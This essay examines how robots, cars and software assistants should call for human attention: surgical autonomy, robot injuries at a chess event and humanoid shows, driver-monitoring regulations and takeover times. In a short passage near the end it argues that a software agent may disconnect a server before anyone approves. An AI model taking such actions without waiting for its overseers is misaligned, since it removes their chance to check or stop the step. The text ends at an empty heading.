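In open surgery, an assistant often holds the thread while the surgeon sews. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested robots on this task, called suture following, and concluded that such assistance is feasible. The robot cannot keep its distance because the thread connects it to the surgeon.

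Holding still is also harder than it sounds, because the patient breathes. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* lists breathing movements and the nearness of large blood vessels among the reasons why autonomous chest surgery will probably take longer to arrive. If tissue rises and falls by a total of *A* in a smooth cycle lasting *T* seconds, then

greatest speed of the tissue = π*A*/*T*.

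Tissue that moves back and forth over 10 mm every four seconds reaches about 8 mm per second. An arm that locks its joints would hold a sharp tip still while the tissue moved against it at that speed. A safer arm would move with the tissue or keep its force low, so its sensors and control software would have to keep working after the "stop".

### Arms that swing outside the patient

The arms also move around outside the body, close to the nurse and the bedside assistant. A surgeon at a remote-control console is looking at a picture from inside the patient and may not see either of them. The port acts as a pivot, so for sideways movements

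speed of the outer end = speed of the tip × length outside / length inside.

Suppose 10 cm of the instrument is inside the patient and 30 cm is outside. If the tip moves at 50 mm per second, the controller's limit in the experiments by Yee and colleagues, the outer end moves at 150 mm per second in the opposite direction. When an assistant watching the video sees the tip go left, the arm is swinging to the right.

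A force limit can protect someone from a blow at this speed, but a hand can still get trapped between two robot arms. An arm that touches someone should give way without moving its tip inside the patient. An arm with spare joints can do this by bending at the elbow while its tip stays in place.

People's hands are most predictably near a robot's arm when they are changing its tools. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the experimental robot SRT-H pauses automatically while people load clips or swap its instruments. A pause that ended after a fixed time would endanger a slow assistant, so the arm should wait until it has evidence that the person's hands are clear.

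Humanoid robots may further crowd the space around the operating table. *RoboAssist* (2026) mentions experiments in which people remotely controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid to help with the endoscope, the camera that shows the inside of the body. A robot that can fall over when it loses power needs to stand where it cannot fall on the patient.

### When the surgeon cannot look up

A surgeon who turns to a separate screen has to look away from the patient. *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery* cites an experiment in which distraction made simulated keyhole surgery tasks take 30% to 40% longer. One remedy is to draw the information over the picture the surgeon is already watching, but the overlay can make the surgeon miss things.

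In 2013, Dixon and colleagues asked surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target in a model cadaver. Some saw the ordinary picture, while others also saw outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The overlay group steered more accurately. But the cadaver contained a loose screw and an optic nerve in a dangerous position. Only one of the 15 people with the overlay noticed either, compared with 12 of the 17 without it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in 1,000 experiments.

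Hults and colleagues review this experiment and three later ones.

| Experiment | What people could notice | Without an overlay | With an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, 2013 | Screw | 7 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon and colleagues, 2013 | Optic nerve | 7 of 17 | 0 of 15 |
| Dixon and colleagues, second experiment | Screw | 15 of 25, with guidance on a second screen | 8 of 25 |
| Marcus and colleagues | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
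| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues | Swab at the edge of the picture | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49 |

The overlay may not be the only cause of the misses. In the experiment by Marcus and colleagues, another ten people had guidance on a separate screen, with nothing drawn over the picture, and only four noticed the clip. In the swab experiment described earlier, Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found that counting instrument movements made people miss more, but overlays made little difference. They suggest that participants in the other experiments missed more because they also had to manage the guidance equipment.

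Most of these experiments have the weaknesses that Hults and colleagues find in other medical studies, such as small groups and more than one surprise. Dixon and colleagues also asked several increasingly specific questions, and it is unclear which one they used to decide that someone had noticed.

Overlays do have advantages. In the cadaver test that *Enhancing Surgical Vision* describes, they cut the average operating time from about 105 minutes to 88, and surgeons reported less mental effort and frustration. In other work by Dixon's group, 97% of participants said that an overlay increased their confidence, though people can feel more confident and still miss a complication.

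Letting surgeons call up the overlay only when they wanted it did not clearly help in the experiment by Marcus and colleagues, where four of the ten people with this option noticed the clip. If a hazard is already marked in the system, such as an artery on the scan, a virtual fixture is a better choice than a picture of the hazard. Someone other than the surgeon should watch for unmarked hazards.

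Automation can remove the other person who might notice a problem, such as an assistant who is holding the camera and sees a loose screw. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI is enabling robots to assist in surgery* (2025) quotes the surgeon Funke praising a robotic camera that followed the surgeon's hands: "This camera lets us do the surgery alone."

The camera can also move at the wrong time. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* that the picture alone does not always show what view the surgeon wants next. Their camera robot therefore follows requests in words, so the surgeon's hands can stay on the instruments. In early tests on a model of the body, the robot succeeded every time at "focus", "overview" and "stop", in 80% of attempts to find or follow an instrument tip, and in only 50% of attempts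 to level the horizon. Until the less reliable movements improve, it would be sensible to keep the camera still during a stitch unless the surgeon asks it to move.

### Robots that perform the steps themselves

Some surgical machines already mill bone to a plan or reshape the surface of an eye with a laser while a clinician supervises, without the surgeon's hand on the controls. The laser starts only after the surgeon has docked it to the eye. Soft tissue, unlike bone, stretches and slips. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes autonomous surgery as still largely confined to academic research.

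In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to clip and cut the duct and artery during gallbladder removal. One neural network chooses the next step and describes it in ordinary language, and another turns the description into movements. Every three seconds, the first network also checks whether something has gone wrong and, if so, replaces the normal instruction with a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), people taught the robot these recoveries by deliberately putting it into bad positions and demonstrating how to get out of them.

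The robot completed all 17 steps on eight pig gallbladders without anyone intervening. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. Self-correction matters in a long procedure because errors accumulate. If each of 17 steps worked 99% of the time and the robot could not recover from failures, it would finish only 84% of procedures. Eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 31%. The gallbladders were also outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with bleeding or movement from breathing.

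In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), the roboticist Axel Krieger, who worked on SRT-H, said that a surgeon would always supervise and could take over. The team ran the robot slowly to give people time to intervene, which provides some protection even with a supervisor who is slow to react. Krieger also hopes that such robots will help tired surgeons late in the day by letting them watch for part of the operation. But Bainbridge's warning about monitoring applies here, because a tired surgeon watching a robot that almost never fails is poorly placed to catch the rare failure.

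Yee and colleagues kept the surgeon more involved. Their robot removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits, in runs of 15 to 34 seconds. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation came next. The key press was necessary because the robot's estimate of the phase matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. The design suits a surgeon who has nothing else to do during those seconds, but not one who is sewing elsewhere in the patient.

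The most dangerous action had protections that did not depend on the surgeon reacting quickly. To switch on the electric cutting current, the robot had to pass five checks:

- its request had to be strong enough
- it had to make the request twice in a row
- the jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed
- someone had to have armed the system
- the operator's safety switch had to allow it

The jaws were closed in every sample recorded while the robot was cutting with electric current. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position, and a program that monitors joint limits stopped the arm before it could act. The surgeon finished by hand, and all four rabbits survived the week of observation.

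SRT-H worked on gallbladders in a laboratory, where a robot can wait indefinitely for a new clip. Waiting will be harder in a living patient, so the robot should plan its pauses for moments when delay does little harm, such as after a clip has closed on an artery, rather than halfway through the cut.

### Signaling doubt

A robot that detects its own uncertainty can hand control to a person before it fails. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) used five neural networks, each predicting how a robot should move a piece of tissue. In successful attempts, the networks' disagreement usually dropped sharply after the first movement. If it did not drop enough, the robot handed over control.

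Without this check, the robot failed in 52.5% of 40 trials on chicken and beef, which deliberately included difficult cases. With it, the robot and the person together failed in 5%. Thompson and colleagues also count needless requests as a danger, because they distract a surgeon who may be needed elsewhere. They choose the threshold that minimizes

missed failures + *p* × needless requests,

where *p* is the chance that a needless request causes a failure somewhere else. In their trials, checking disagreement about position alone missed two failures and made four needless requests. Checking position and rotation together missed only one failure but made nine needless requests. The stricter check is therefore better only if *p* is below 20%, since 1 + 9*p* is less than 2 + 4*p* only below that value. A surgeon who is free to help probably has a much lower *p*, but for one in the middle of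 a delicate stitch it could be higher.

An alarm can also watch the result of each movement. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a network on successful runs to predict what the camera should see after the robot moves. The bigger the surprise, the higher the score. To set the alarm threshold, they recorded the highest score in each of *N* further successful runs and sorted these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

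(*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm in a successful run. With 39 runs and an α of 5%, it is the 38th score, or the second highest. This limits false alarms as long as later runs resemble the earlier ones, but it guarantees nothing about how many failures the alarm will catch.

Using the camera on the robot's wrist, the main version caught 95.6% of failures in tests on four surgical tasks and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. That is good for one task, but if each of 17 steps had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 35% of otherwise perfect operations would include at least one. If only 1% of steps failed, 28% of the alarms would be genuine, and surgeons could easily learn to ignore them.

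The alarm also came an average of about one second after the failure began. An instrument tip moving at 50 mm per second could travel 5 cm in that time. The robot should therefore slow down or hold as soon as the score rises, before it alerts the surgeon. A false alarm would then cause a short delay instead of interrupting the surgeon.

### The chess robot in Moscow

A chess robot at the Moscow Chess Open also held on when it should have let go, and broke a boy's finger on 19 July 2022. AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes a video in which the robot took one of the boy's pieces, then grabbed his finger as he tried to make his move. According to a press report quoted by Jerz's Literacy Weblog (2022), it held the finger for several seconds while four adults struggled to free him. He finished the tournament with his finger in a cast.

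The organizers mostly blamed the boy's timing. Sergei Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the boy should have given the robot time to respond (The Moscow Times, *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger*, 2022). The federation's vice president, Sergei Smagin, said the boy had probably broken the safety rules without noticing while "in time trouble", or short of time on the chess clock. Lazarev also conceded that the robot's operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws" (Angelova and McCluskey, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*, 2022).

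Smagin's explanation is an argument against the waiting rule. A chess clock rewards fast play, so a player is most likely to forget to wait when the game is most absorbing. Smagin added that the robot had played for 15 years without an incident, but that may be largely because its opponents, who may have been mostly older than seven, waited or pulled their hands back.

A limit on the gripper's force would probably have prevented the fracture. To lift a piece between two fingers, a gripper needs a force of

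F = *mg* / (2μ),

where *m* is the mass of the piece, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between the piece and the gripper. A 50-gram piece with a μ of 0.5 needs about 0.5 newtons. Even with ten times that force, the grip would only be about as strong as the weight of half a liter of water. It would be uncomfortable on a child's finger but very unlikely to break it, and the boy could have pulled free. The arm would need a separate limit on how hard it can press down, or it could crush a finger against the board.

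A camera or light curtain could also keep the arm away from the board while a hand is over it, and the gripper could open if it closed on something wider or softer than a chess piece. But a hand that starts 30 cm away and moves at 2.0 m/s arrives in 0.15 seconds, which may not give the arm time to stop. The force limit is more dependable because it still works when the sensors react too late.

An emergency stop might not have helped, because many grippers stay closed when they lose power so that they don't drop what they are carrying. That is the right design for an instrument clamped on an artery, but a chess robot's gripper should open when it loses power. Some automatic chessboards avoid the problem by moving the pieces with magnets from below.

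### Children at humanoid shows

Humanoid robots that kick and punch for an audience are more dangerous than a chess robot because their movements are fast and powerful by design. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (Hu, 2026) describes two injuries to children in China. In November 2025, staff demonstrating a robot to a kindergarten group at a science museum in Xiangyang misjudged the safe distance, and the robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the upper lip. In March 2026, four humanoids were performing behind a safety line in a shopping mall in Linyi. Staff repeatedly told people to keep back, but children crossed the line to touch the robots, and one robot's leg hit a boy during a martial arts routine.

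A representative of the company that rented out the Linyi robots said that a robot could not stop a movement in time once it had received the command. In June 2026, *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (Herda, 2026) reported that a robot had kicked a small child in the stomach during an ordinary tour attended by children and adults.

If a robot cannot break off a movement, the audience has to stand much further away. The clear space it needs is roughly

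distance = reach of the leg + speed of the child × time until the robot is still.

Suppose the robot's leg reaches 0.8 m and a child runs toward it at 1.6 m/s. If the robot can stop in 1.1 seconds, the worst case Ding and colleagues gave for their walking humanoid, it needs about 2.6 m of clearance. If it has to finish a ten-second routine first, it needs 16.8 m, and few shopping malls have that much room. Designers could shorten the wait by dividing routines into short sequences that each end with both feet on the ground, so the robot can stop between them.

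The operators may also have little training. A former operator told Hu that people need no license and can learn to run a common model in an hour or two, and that robots sometimes bump into children. Zhou Di, an engineer on a Chinese government expert panel, said that many shows do not reduce the robots' force or range of movement because doing so would spoil the effect. Zhou also warned against relying on the robot to avoid people, since children run suddenly and a crowd can block its sensors.

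### Robots that play sports

A table-tennis robot can stay farther from its opponent than a chess robot can, because it can play from its own end of a 2.74 m table. The ball crosses the table but does little harm, because it weighs 2.7 grams and carries about 0.5 joules at 20 m/s. By comparison, 5 kg of robot arm swinging at 5 m/s carries over 60 joules.

The table alone does not guarantee a safe distance. Suppose that the arm swings at 5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.2 seconds. With the walking speed and fixed allowances of the assembly bench, the protective separation distance is

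1.6 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 + ½ × 5 × 0.2 + 0.16 = 1.64 m.

A player reaching for a short ball may have a hand at the net, which is 1.37 m from the robot's end of the table. The robot could then swing at full speed only from at least 27 cm behind the table. To return short balls itself, it would have to move more slowly near the net and would lose some points as a result. A virtual fixture could enforce these limits, just as one keeps a surgical tool away from an artery.

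Players also walk around the table to pick up balls, so a sensor on the robot's side should stop the arm whenever someone comes near, including between points, when the player is no longer thinking about the robot. In sports such as football, robot and player would share the same ground, so the robot needs to be light, padded and weak enough that a collision at playing speed does no harm.

### Are rules and barriers enough?

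Rules and barriers prevent some injuries, and people who run robot shows can reasonably say that most shows end without one. But the protections in Moscow, Linyi and Xiangyang all depended on somebody paying attention and doing the right thing at the right moment. In Moscow, the boy did not wait as the rule required. In Linyi, children ignored a line and spoken warnings. In Xiangyang, the adults who were supposed to judge the distance got it wrong.

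A solid barrier, by contrast, stops even a child who has not noticed it. Neither accident Hu describes involved one. Zhou recommends solid barriers for any show with kicks or arm swings, along with mandatory limits on force and range of movement and an emergency stop within easy reach. A barrier would suit a martial arts show, where the audience only watches, but not surgery or chess, where the machine has to reach the patient or share a board with its opponent.

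Liability law may not give manufacturers a reason to build in protection. A lawyer told Hu that the operator would usually be liable for an injury and the venue partly liable, while the manufacturer would have to pay only if there was evidence of a defect. The manufacturer's liability could therefore depend on whether a humanoid that cannot stop a kick partway through counts as defective.

Beijing's economic development zone is testing a permit system for commercial robot shows, with a safety officer present and an electronic fence that keeps each robot inside its area. The fence would not stop a child from running in to touch the robot.

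## When should a machine call for attention, and what if nobody answers?

Cars have the most explicit rules on when a machine should call for attention and what it should do if nobody answers. The rules rely on *driver monitoring*, which uses in-car sensors to estimate how attentive the driver is, mainly from their eyes and head. Some of the rules are law, while meeting others only earns a car points in a safety rating.

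### When a driver counts as distracted

The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, sets out which driver states a car should detect.

| Driver state | Definition |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Repeated glances away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
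| Phone use | The same pattern, with the glances going to a phone |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes not back on the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or closed for 6 seconds or more |

At 90 km/h a car travels 75 m in 3 seconds. The limit on repeated glances is for drivers who never look away for that long. A driver who alternates between two seconds looking at a phone and two seconds looking at the road reaches the limit of 10 seconds' total time looking away after 18 seconds. The count resets only when the driver has looked at the road long enough to take in the whole situation.

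All these definitions depend on the eyes, so they miss a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), the law on cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision, acknowledges that monitoring cannot yet directly detect this. An amended version (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) partly addresses the problem for hands-free driving. The car must prompt the driver to pay attention if their gaze has not moved for a significant time, presumably because people who are following the traffic move their eyes.

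### Getting ready before warning

When a driver looks away, the car should first respond silently, by entering *high-sensitivity mode* within one second. In this mode, it warns or brakes earlier because the driver seems inattentive. The car gives an audible or vibrating warning, together with a visual signal, only once looking away counts as a distraction. If the driver still does not respond, an emergency function slows the car to a safe stop, or to below 10 km/h, while steering it and keeping its distance from traffic ahead.

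Euro NCAP requires the emergency function to start within 5 seconds of a distinct warning phase. If that phase begins as soon as the driver counts as unresponsive, the slowest permitted sequence at 90 km/h is as follows.

| Time since looking away | What the car does | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Enters high-sensitivity mode | 25 m |
| 4 s | Warns of distraction | 100 m |
| 7 s | Treats the driver as unresponsive and starts the distinct warning | 175 m |
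| 12 s | Starts the emergency function | 300 m |

This sequence is far too slow for a driver with a stopped car 100 m ahead, who depends on the automatic brakes. In high-sensitivity mode, the collision warning or the braking must come at least 200 milliseconds earlier than for an attentive driver. At 90 km/h that is 5 m. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and those 5 m are just enough for it to stop in time, then without them it would hit the obstacle at

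√(2 × 8 × 5) = 8.9 m/s, or about 32 km/h.

An extra 200 milliseconds helps less if the car only warns, because a distracted driver may need much longer to look up and react. But warning earlier still helps. In simulator experiments that John Lee and colleagues published in 2002, an early collision warning reduced distracted drivers' collisions by about 81% compared with no warning, and a late one by 50%.

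The emergency function can create a new danger if it stops the car in a lane with moving traffic. In both fatal Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated, the car hit a stationary vehicle. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) therefore gives 10 points for bringing the car to a controlled stop or a crawl, and up to 5 more for moving it to a slower lane or an emergency lane. A car that stops in its lane can still score well without the optional extra points.

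### Turning the warnings off

A car that both warns and intervenes may stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one. High-sensitivity mode stays on, and the driver cannot override it. Warnings about sleep also continue.

Euro NCAP (2025) acknowledged that driver-assistance systems had drawn criticism for annoying warnings and intrusive interventions. Euro NCAP allows drivers to switch the whole system off, as long as this takes more than a single push of a button. If a driver would otherwise do that, it makes sense for the car to stay silent but still brake early, which is safer than driving with the monitoring turned off.

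The scoring treats mirrors similarly. Looking in a mirror for several seconds is part of driving, so a warning would be a nuisance. But the driver cannot see the road ahead while doing it, so a car earns points for preparing to brake and none for warning.

The permission to stay silent may be too generous. One acknowledgment in the first minute covers a four-hour drive, during which the driver could become much less attentive. The definition of an unresponsive driver also depends partly on the driver ignoring a distraction warning, so if the car no longer gives that warning, a driver who falls ill and slumps over with open eyes may never meet the definition. Manufacturers may use other ways to detect an unresponsive driver, and a car with silenced warnings needs one, such as a timer that keeps running in the background.

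### Deadlines in Regulation 171

Under Regulation 171, the driver remains responsible even when the car is steering. The original version required the car to prompt drivers to put their hands back on the wheel after 5 seconds off it, or up to 10 if the car could confirm that they were watching the road. The amended version, which became binding on 26 September 2025 according to the United Nations (2025), lets cars omit these prompts on highways at up to 130 km/h.

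In exchange, the car must react sooner when the driver looks away at high speed. The limit is 5 seconds up to 60 km/h and then falls steadily to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h:

longest look away = 5 − 1.5 × (speed − 60) / 70 seconds.

Even with a shorter time limit, the faster car travels further before it alerts the driver: about 126 m in 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, compared with 83 m in 5 seconds at 60 km/h. Keeping the distance to 83 m at 130 km/h would require a limit of 2.3 seconds.

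If the driver does not look back at the road, the car has to escalate. The Official Journal of the European Union gives these deadlines for hands-free driving at 130 km/h.

| Time since looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 126 m |
| 6.5 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 235 m |
| 11.5 s | Tell the driver to take control | 415 m |
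| 16.5 s | Start responding without the driver | 596 m |

The final response brings the car to a stop. A car may act sooner or skip steps, and a well-designed one probably should. After using this final response once, or giving repeated strong warnings, the car must switch off the assistance for at least 30 minutes.

The United Nations forum that writes these rules adopted another revision in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It covers maneuvers that the car starts by itself, both off highways and during hands-free driving, and strengthens driver monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. The chair of the group that drafted the revision replied that each revision added new uses and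 was not meant to fix safety problems in the one before. Norway also objected that the new permissions could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

That objection is reasonable, because a car that steers, changes lanes and needs no hands on the wheel leaves the driver little to do except watch, which Bainbridge thought people could not do for long.

### Handing the driving back

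UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in their lane under certain conditions, letting the driver do something else. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) reports an amendment that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. When the car reaches a situation it cannot handle, it makes a *takeover request*, a signal for a person to resume control.

The regulation normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to the car's request before the car begins to stop by itself. According to the text that MarkLines reproduces, the car must also suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens as soon as it makes the request. This is a clever way to reach someone absorbed in a film, because it removes the distraction instead of adding another signal, but it doesn't work if the film is on the driver's own phone.

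A car that will stop if nobody answers has to make its request early enough. If it travels at speed *v*, gives the driver a time *t* to respond and then brakes at *a*, it needs

distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

If a car gives its driver 10 seconds to respond and then brakes gently at 4 m/s², it travels about 200 m before stopping from 60 km/h and 524 m from 130 km/h. Its map can show a highway exit or the end of a mapped road that far ahead, but its sensors often cannot detect a stopped vehicle or a fallen load from half a kilometer away. The car has to handle those hazards itself, because a takeover request would come too late.

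### How long do people take?

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated driving. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. The effect of earlier takeovers suggests that experiments that repeat them may underestimate how long people take on the road, where a request could come as a surprise after months without one.

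Average response times are a poor basis for a deadline because some people take much longer. Zhang and colleagues also found that response times varied more when the average was longer. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers were asked to take over with no emergency and no time limit. The median response took about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, so a 10-second deadline would have run out before that driver took over.

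Some of these drivers were probably slow because nothing was urgent. A shorter deadline can make drivers respond faster but drive worse. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' notice of an obstacle, and those with less time reacted sooner but drove less well. A 2022 meta-analysis by Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia found that takeovers went better when drivers had more time, and worse when they had been busy with another task.

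### Touching the wheel is not enough

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button, which is long before the driver understands the traffic. In 2017 Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the other cars had been and how fast they were going. People placed the cars better the longer they had watched, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

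Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of the steering after automated driving.

Keeping drivers' hands on the wheel may not solve this. Linda Pipkorn and colleagues (2021) analyzed a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary object, which the automation did not avoid. Trent Victor and colleagues had earlier reported that 21 of the drivers (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the object. Pipkorn and colleagues found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. All those who crashed had trusted the car to deal with the object.

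Regulation 171 only partly distinguishes having hands on the wheel from understanding the traffic. The amended version requires manufacturers to prevent misuse such as tapping the wheel to silence a request. A driver counts as visually attentive again after looking at the road for a time the manufacturer chooses, which must be at least 200 milliseconds. If the driver then looks away for a second or more within the next two seconds, the car must immediately repeat the request. This catches a token glance, but 200 milliseconds is a small fraction of the time people in Lu's experiment needed to learn where the other cars were.

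A handover would be safer if the car kept steering and braking while the driver catches up, and withdrew its help gradually. The car could also ask the driver to take over at an easier moment. If the car can predict that its automation will end in two kilometers, it can ask on a straight, quiet stretch instead of just before a junction.

### Light, sound, touch or brakes

A light or a message on a screen is the weakest way to reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, because the driver has to see it first. A message can explain what is wrong, but reading it may take time. A message on the dashboard also draws the driver's eyes there instead of to the traffic, and Regulation 171 does not count the dashboard as part of the road scene. Both sets of rules therefore generally pair a visual signal with sound or touch.

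Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual request. But music can mask a sound, and drivers under heavy load may miss one, as the pilots did. A vibration in the seat or the wheel is more private, so passengers are less likely to complain about it. In hands-free driving, though, a driver whose hands are off the wheel won't feel it vibrate.

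A stronger touch may be harder to ignore. On a test track in 2011, Garrick Forkenbrock and colleagues at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that a tug on the seat belt was especially good at getting distracted drivers to look up.

A brief brake pulse also reaches the whole body, and it starts the braking that the driver should be doing. Braking at 3 m/s² for 0.3 seconds takes about 3 km/h off the car's speed, which helps slightly even if the driver doesn't notice. But the pulse doesn't show the driver what is wrong, and the driver may mistake it for a fault. An unnecessary pulse is also more dangerous than an unnecessary beep on a wet or icy road, or with another car close behind. A pulse is therefore suited to a hazard that the car has confirmed, while a sound is better for a driver who has merely looked away.

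### When a warning makes things worse

Even an accurate warning system gives mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver faces a serious risk of hitting the car ahead once every 50,000 km, and that the system catches 95% of these cases but gives a false alarm every 500 km. Over 50,000 km, the driver hears 100 false alarms and about one real one. Halving the false alarms would nearly double the share of warnings that are real, while catching every emergency would barely change it.

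Drivers can turn off a system like this as well as tune it out. In a 2018 study of cars brought in for service, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of cars, but lane-keeping systems in only 51%. The difference may be partly due to how often each system interrupts, since a driver can cross lane markings many times on an ordinary trip without being in danger.

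Some unneeded warnings do more harm than others. In a 2007 experiment, Monica Lees and John Lee compared alarms that had no visible cause with unneeded alarms that drivers could understand, such as a warning about a car braking ahead. Alarms with no visible cause made drivers less trusting and less likely to respond, while the understandable ones made them more trusting and more likely to respond. A system should therefore warn most sparingly when it cannot show the driver a reason.

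Attention sensing can remove many unneeded warnings, because a driver who is watching the car ahead has usually noticed it slowing down. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) allows a later collision warning for an attentive driver in the basic tests, and no response at all in some harder ones. If the monitoring fails, the car must return to its normal setting within a second.

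This kind of relaxation is unsafe if attention sensing is wrong. The 21 people who crashed on the test track were all looking at the object, and a car that judged attention by gaze might have delayed its warning to them. It would be safer to delay only the warning for drivers who seem attentive and keep emergency braking the same for everyone.

False braking is worse than a false warning, because the driver cannot ignore it and the car behind may not stop in time. If a car brakes especially hard in some of these tests, its manufacturer must show Euro NCAP that the car rarely brakes that hard without cause on real roads.

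### Does the same rule work outside cars?

The driving rules suggest that a machine should ask for help only when it has a deadline for the answer, a safe fallback action if none comes, and enough time before the danger for a slow person to respond. In symbols,

time until harm ≥ time allowed for an answer + time the fallback action needs.

If there is no time to ask, as with the chess robot in Moscow, the machine should act first and explain afterward.

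The rule works well for the arm at the assembly bench. By holding a part back until the worker's hand has moved away, the arm requests space and waits safely. It needs no deadline, because waiting only delays the work.

A software agent that needs approval to erase a database can usually wait for an answer. A deadline could be dangerous if the agent treated silence as approval and went ahead after ten minutes. If nobody answers in time, the machine should always take the safer option, which in this case is to leave the database alone. But waiting is not always safe. An agent that detects an intruder copying customer files may need to disconnect a server before anyone replies, provided that somebody can easily reconnect it.

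Surgery is harder because the safe fallback depends on what the instrument is doing. Before starting each step, the robot therefore needs a plan for what to do if nobody answers, and it should not start a step that has no safe place to pause.

Some machines cannot deal with a problem themselves when nobody answers. A hospital bedside monitor can detect a change in a patient's heart rhythm, but it cannot treat the patient. If the nurse does not answer, the monitor can only call someone else, so the hospital has to make sure a second person is free to come.

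## When should an assistant interrupt, wait or go ahead?

A software agent usually has more time than a car. When it reaches a doubtful step, it can interrupt the person, hold its question until they are free, or go ahead and let them correct the result later. The best choice depends on how likely the step is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how carefully a busy person would check the step.

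### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a way to choose between interrupting, waiting and going ahead. Its example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

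Horvitz compares these options by *expected utility*, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the help, then

expected utility of acting = *p* × *u*(acting when wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(acting when unwanted),

where *u* is the value of an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form. Suppose, using invented figures, that the outcomes have these values.

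| | User wants the help | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

LookOut should then do nothing if *p* is below 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 80%, and act if it is higher.

Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse for a user who is deeply focused on another task. An unwanted question presumably is too. If deep focus lowers the value of an unwanted action to 0 and of an unwanted question to 0.5, LookOut should ask only when *p* is between 50% and 83%. At 40%, it should ask a user who has time, but not a focused one. Hurry can have the opposite effect, because a rushed user loses more when the assistant fails to do something they wanted.

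LookOut also had a fallback for when nobody answered its question. It waited, for longer if *p* was high, and then withdrew the question without doing anything.

A wrong guess by LookOut did little harm because it only opened an unneeded calendar window. A coding agent that guesses wrong can delete a folder, so when it asks before acting, it matters a great deal whether the person answering would spot the mistake. Horvitz's formula includes this only indirectly, in the value of asking.

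### Waiting for a pause

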